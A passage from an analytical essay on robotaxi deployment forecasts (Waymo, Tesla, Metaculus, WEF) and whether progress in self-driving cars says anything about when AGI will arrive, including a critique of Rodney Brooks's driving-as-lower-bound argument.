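Forecasts of where robotaxis will operate are more cautious. The World Economic Forum expects large numbers of them in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035, mostly in China and the United States. If Waymo adds even ten American cities a year, it alone will pass 40 around 2029, although many of those cities might have only a few dozen cars. In McKinsey's *Where to next?*, industry experts expected robotaxis to be deployed worldwide on a large scale in 2030. Their dates for most uses of automated driving were one to two years later than in the 2023 survey.

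isinlorcasens (2020) asked Metaculus users when 5, 10 and 20 percent of Americans would have access to Level 4 or Level 5 driving. In November 2025 their median answers were October 2028, December 2030 and May 2034, but only 12 people had taken part. Waymo's service areas now cover roughly 1,800 square miles. If about 5,000 people live in each square mile, which is a guess, the service already reaches between 2 and 3 percent of the population, so the first of those dates looks reasonable.

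Opinion on Level 5 is much more divided. In January 2025, Metaculus' *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed* had a median of June 2030 for commercial availability, with a lower quartile of October 2026 and an upper quartile of July 2037. By September 2025 the median was earlier, at August 2029. The lower-quartile date has now passed without a Level 5 car. S&P Global Mobility (2023) said that Level 5 was "simply not going to happen anytime soon" and expected very few personal vehicles on sale to have even a limited form of Level 4 by 2035. The Metaculus median makes sense only if Level 5 doesn't require AGI of the kind FRI's experts expect around 2050, or if AGI comes far sooner than they think.

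### What would still slow a perfect driver

Slow deployment isn't necessarily evidence that the software drives badly. One way to separate safety problems from other causes of delay is to ask which obstacles would remain if an AGI drove the cars.

Most of the cost would remain even if the driving system were more intelligent. Nearly half the miles that Waymo drives in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard, so the fare for each passenger mile has to cover the cost of almost two miles. A more intelligent system would still have to travel to the next pick-up. It might need less remote help, though, and Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether the services make money.

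Preparing a new city is more closely tied to the limits of narrow systems. According to El Español, Waymo first sends cars with human drivers to map the streets, then tests with specialists before it carries passengers. A person can drive in an unfamiliar city on the day they arrive, and presumably an AGI could too, so the months of preparation are partly due to using software that can't. An operator using an AGI would still need depots, chargers and cleaners.

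The law can keep a car out of a place where its software would work. All eight cities where Tesla runs around the clock are in Texas and Florida, while its Bay Area cars are still supervised. Permits are a more likely explanation than differences in the streets, because Waymo drives unsupervised in the Bay Area and in most of Tesla's eight cities. The World Economic Forum expects caution in Europe until at least 2030. Waymo plans to reach Madrid in 2027, which will test that forecast.

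Public consent is harder to predict. In *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*, Sriram reports that Michael Brous, chief financial officer of the ride-hailing company Lyft, said robotaxis would take "a long time" to scale. He cited hardware, regulation, operations and a backlash against AI over data centres and job losses. People who are angry about AI in general might object even more to a car driven by an AGI. Operators could also lose public support without any change in their injury rates, for example by causing traffic jams. Brooks blames Waymo for jams that lasted for hours in northern San Francisco on July 4, 2026, when crowds came to watch fireworks.

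The freeway ban is the main current limit on deployment that comes from how the systems drive. A forecaster who thinks narrow systems can match human drivers should treat it as a delay of uncertain length. One who thinks driving needs general intelligence might expect the same problem to return on each new kind of road. One fault can also slow expansion well beyond the place where it occurred, as when Waymo stopped freeway rides in three other markets that California doesn't regulate.

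### From driving back to AGI dates

Some people reason in the other direction and use slow progress in driving to argue that AGI is far off. Brooks did this in 2019, on the grounds that driving is a lower bound on human-level intelligence. As a rule for forecasts, this says that for any year t

P(AGI by t) ≤ P(some machine can drive anywhere by t)

He then cited Urmson's estimate that driverless cars would take "30 to 50 years", or until 2049 to 2069. He considered driving a very low bound for AGI, so he concluded that even the experts surveyed in a book by Martin Ford, whose average estimate for AGI was about 2099, were wildly optimistic.

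If AGI includes the ability to drive, it can't arrive before machines can drive, but Urmson's number isn't a date for that ability. A reader pointed out in the comments that Urmson had predicted in another interview "small-scale deployments in the next five years", after which the technology would "phase in over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks insisted that Urmson meant Level 5. The reader's interpretation fits the quotation better, because a phase-in is the spread of a technology that already works. Machines could learn to drive everywhere in 2035 and still need until 2065 to replace most human drivers, so a date for widespread use can't serve as the earliest date for AGI.

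Even with the right number, the inequality doesn't show which forecast to change. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30 percent chance by 2035 but gives a machine that can drive anywhere only 20 percent. To resolve the conflict, the forecaster could lower the first number, as Brooks would, or raise the second on the grounds that an AGI would solve driving when it arrived. Slow progress by today's driving companies supports lowering the AGI forecast only to the extent that AGI would come from similar methods.

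In late 2023, a forum user asked why robotaxis were still so scarce if AGI was near. One commenter replied that a decade or so is a long time in AI, since neural networks had been a neglected area of the field twelve years earlier. The reply is a good argument against ruling out early AGI, but it gives no reason to expect it.

Events since then have weakened the inference. In 2025, FRI's median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. Epoch AI, which maintains the problems, declared the hardest tier saturated in September 2026. That autumn, driverless cars were still driving into closed freeway lanes. Mayland mentions Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. If the paradox explains this difference, how well AI drives in a given year is a poor guide to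 what it can do in mathematics or programming.

Brooks can still say that a system that solves research mathematics but can't drive isn't yet an AGI, and by that definition the inequality holds. But many people who ask about AGI dates want to know when AI will transform science or office work, which could happen first. FRI's definition of AGI concerns jobs that are mainly non-physical, so a system could meet it without driving a car.

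In a 2024 essay, Andrej Karpathy used driving as a case study of how automation spreads. Machines took over driving gradually, first as driver assistance and then completely in a few places, and he expected more general AI to change the economy in a similar way. The fleets' growth since then fits his description. Mayland similarly compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. The comparison works better for physical jobs than for others, because a company can give an improved language model to millions of users in a day, while Waymo has to buy cars and open depots.

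Success in driving is also weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Waymo's expansion from five areas to 15 in under a year might only mean that it had more money and more cars. The evidence of general ability would be stronger if the preparation needed for each new city fell close to zero, so that a car could drive in Madrid after only reading the local rules, as a visiting motorist can. Others could track this if Waymo published how many supervised miles it drives in each city before its first driverless trip there.
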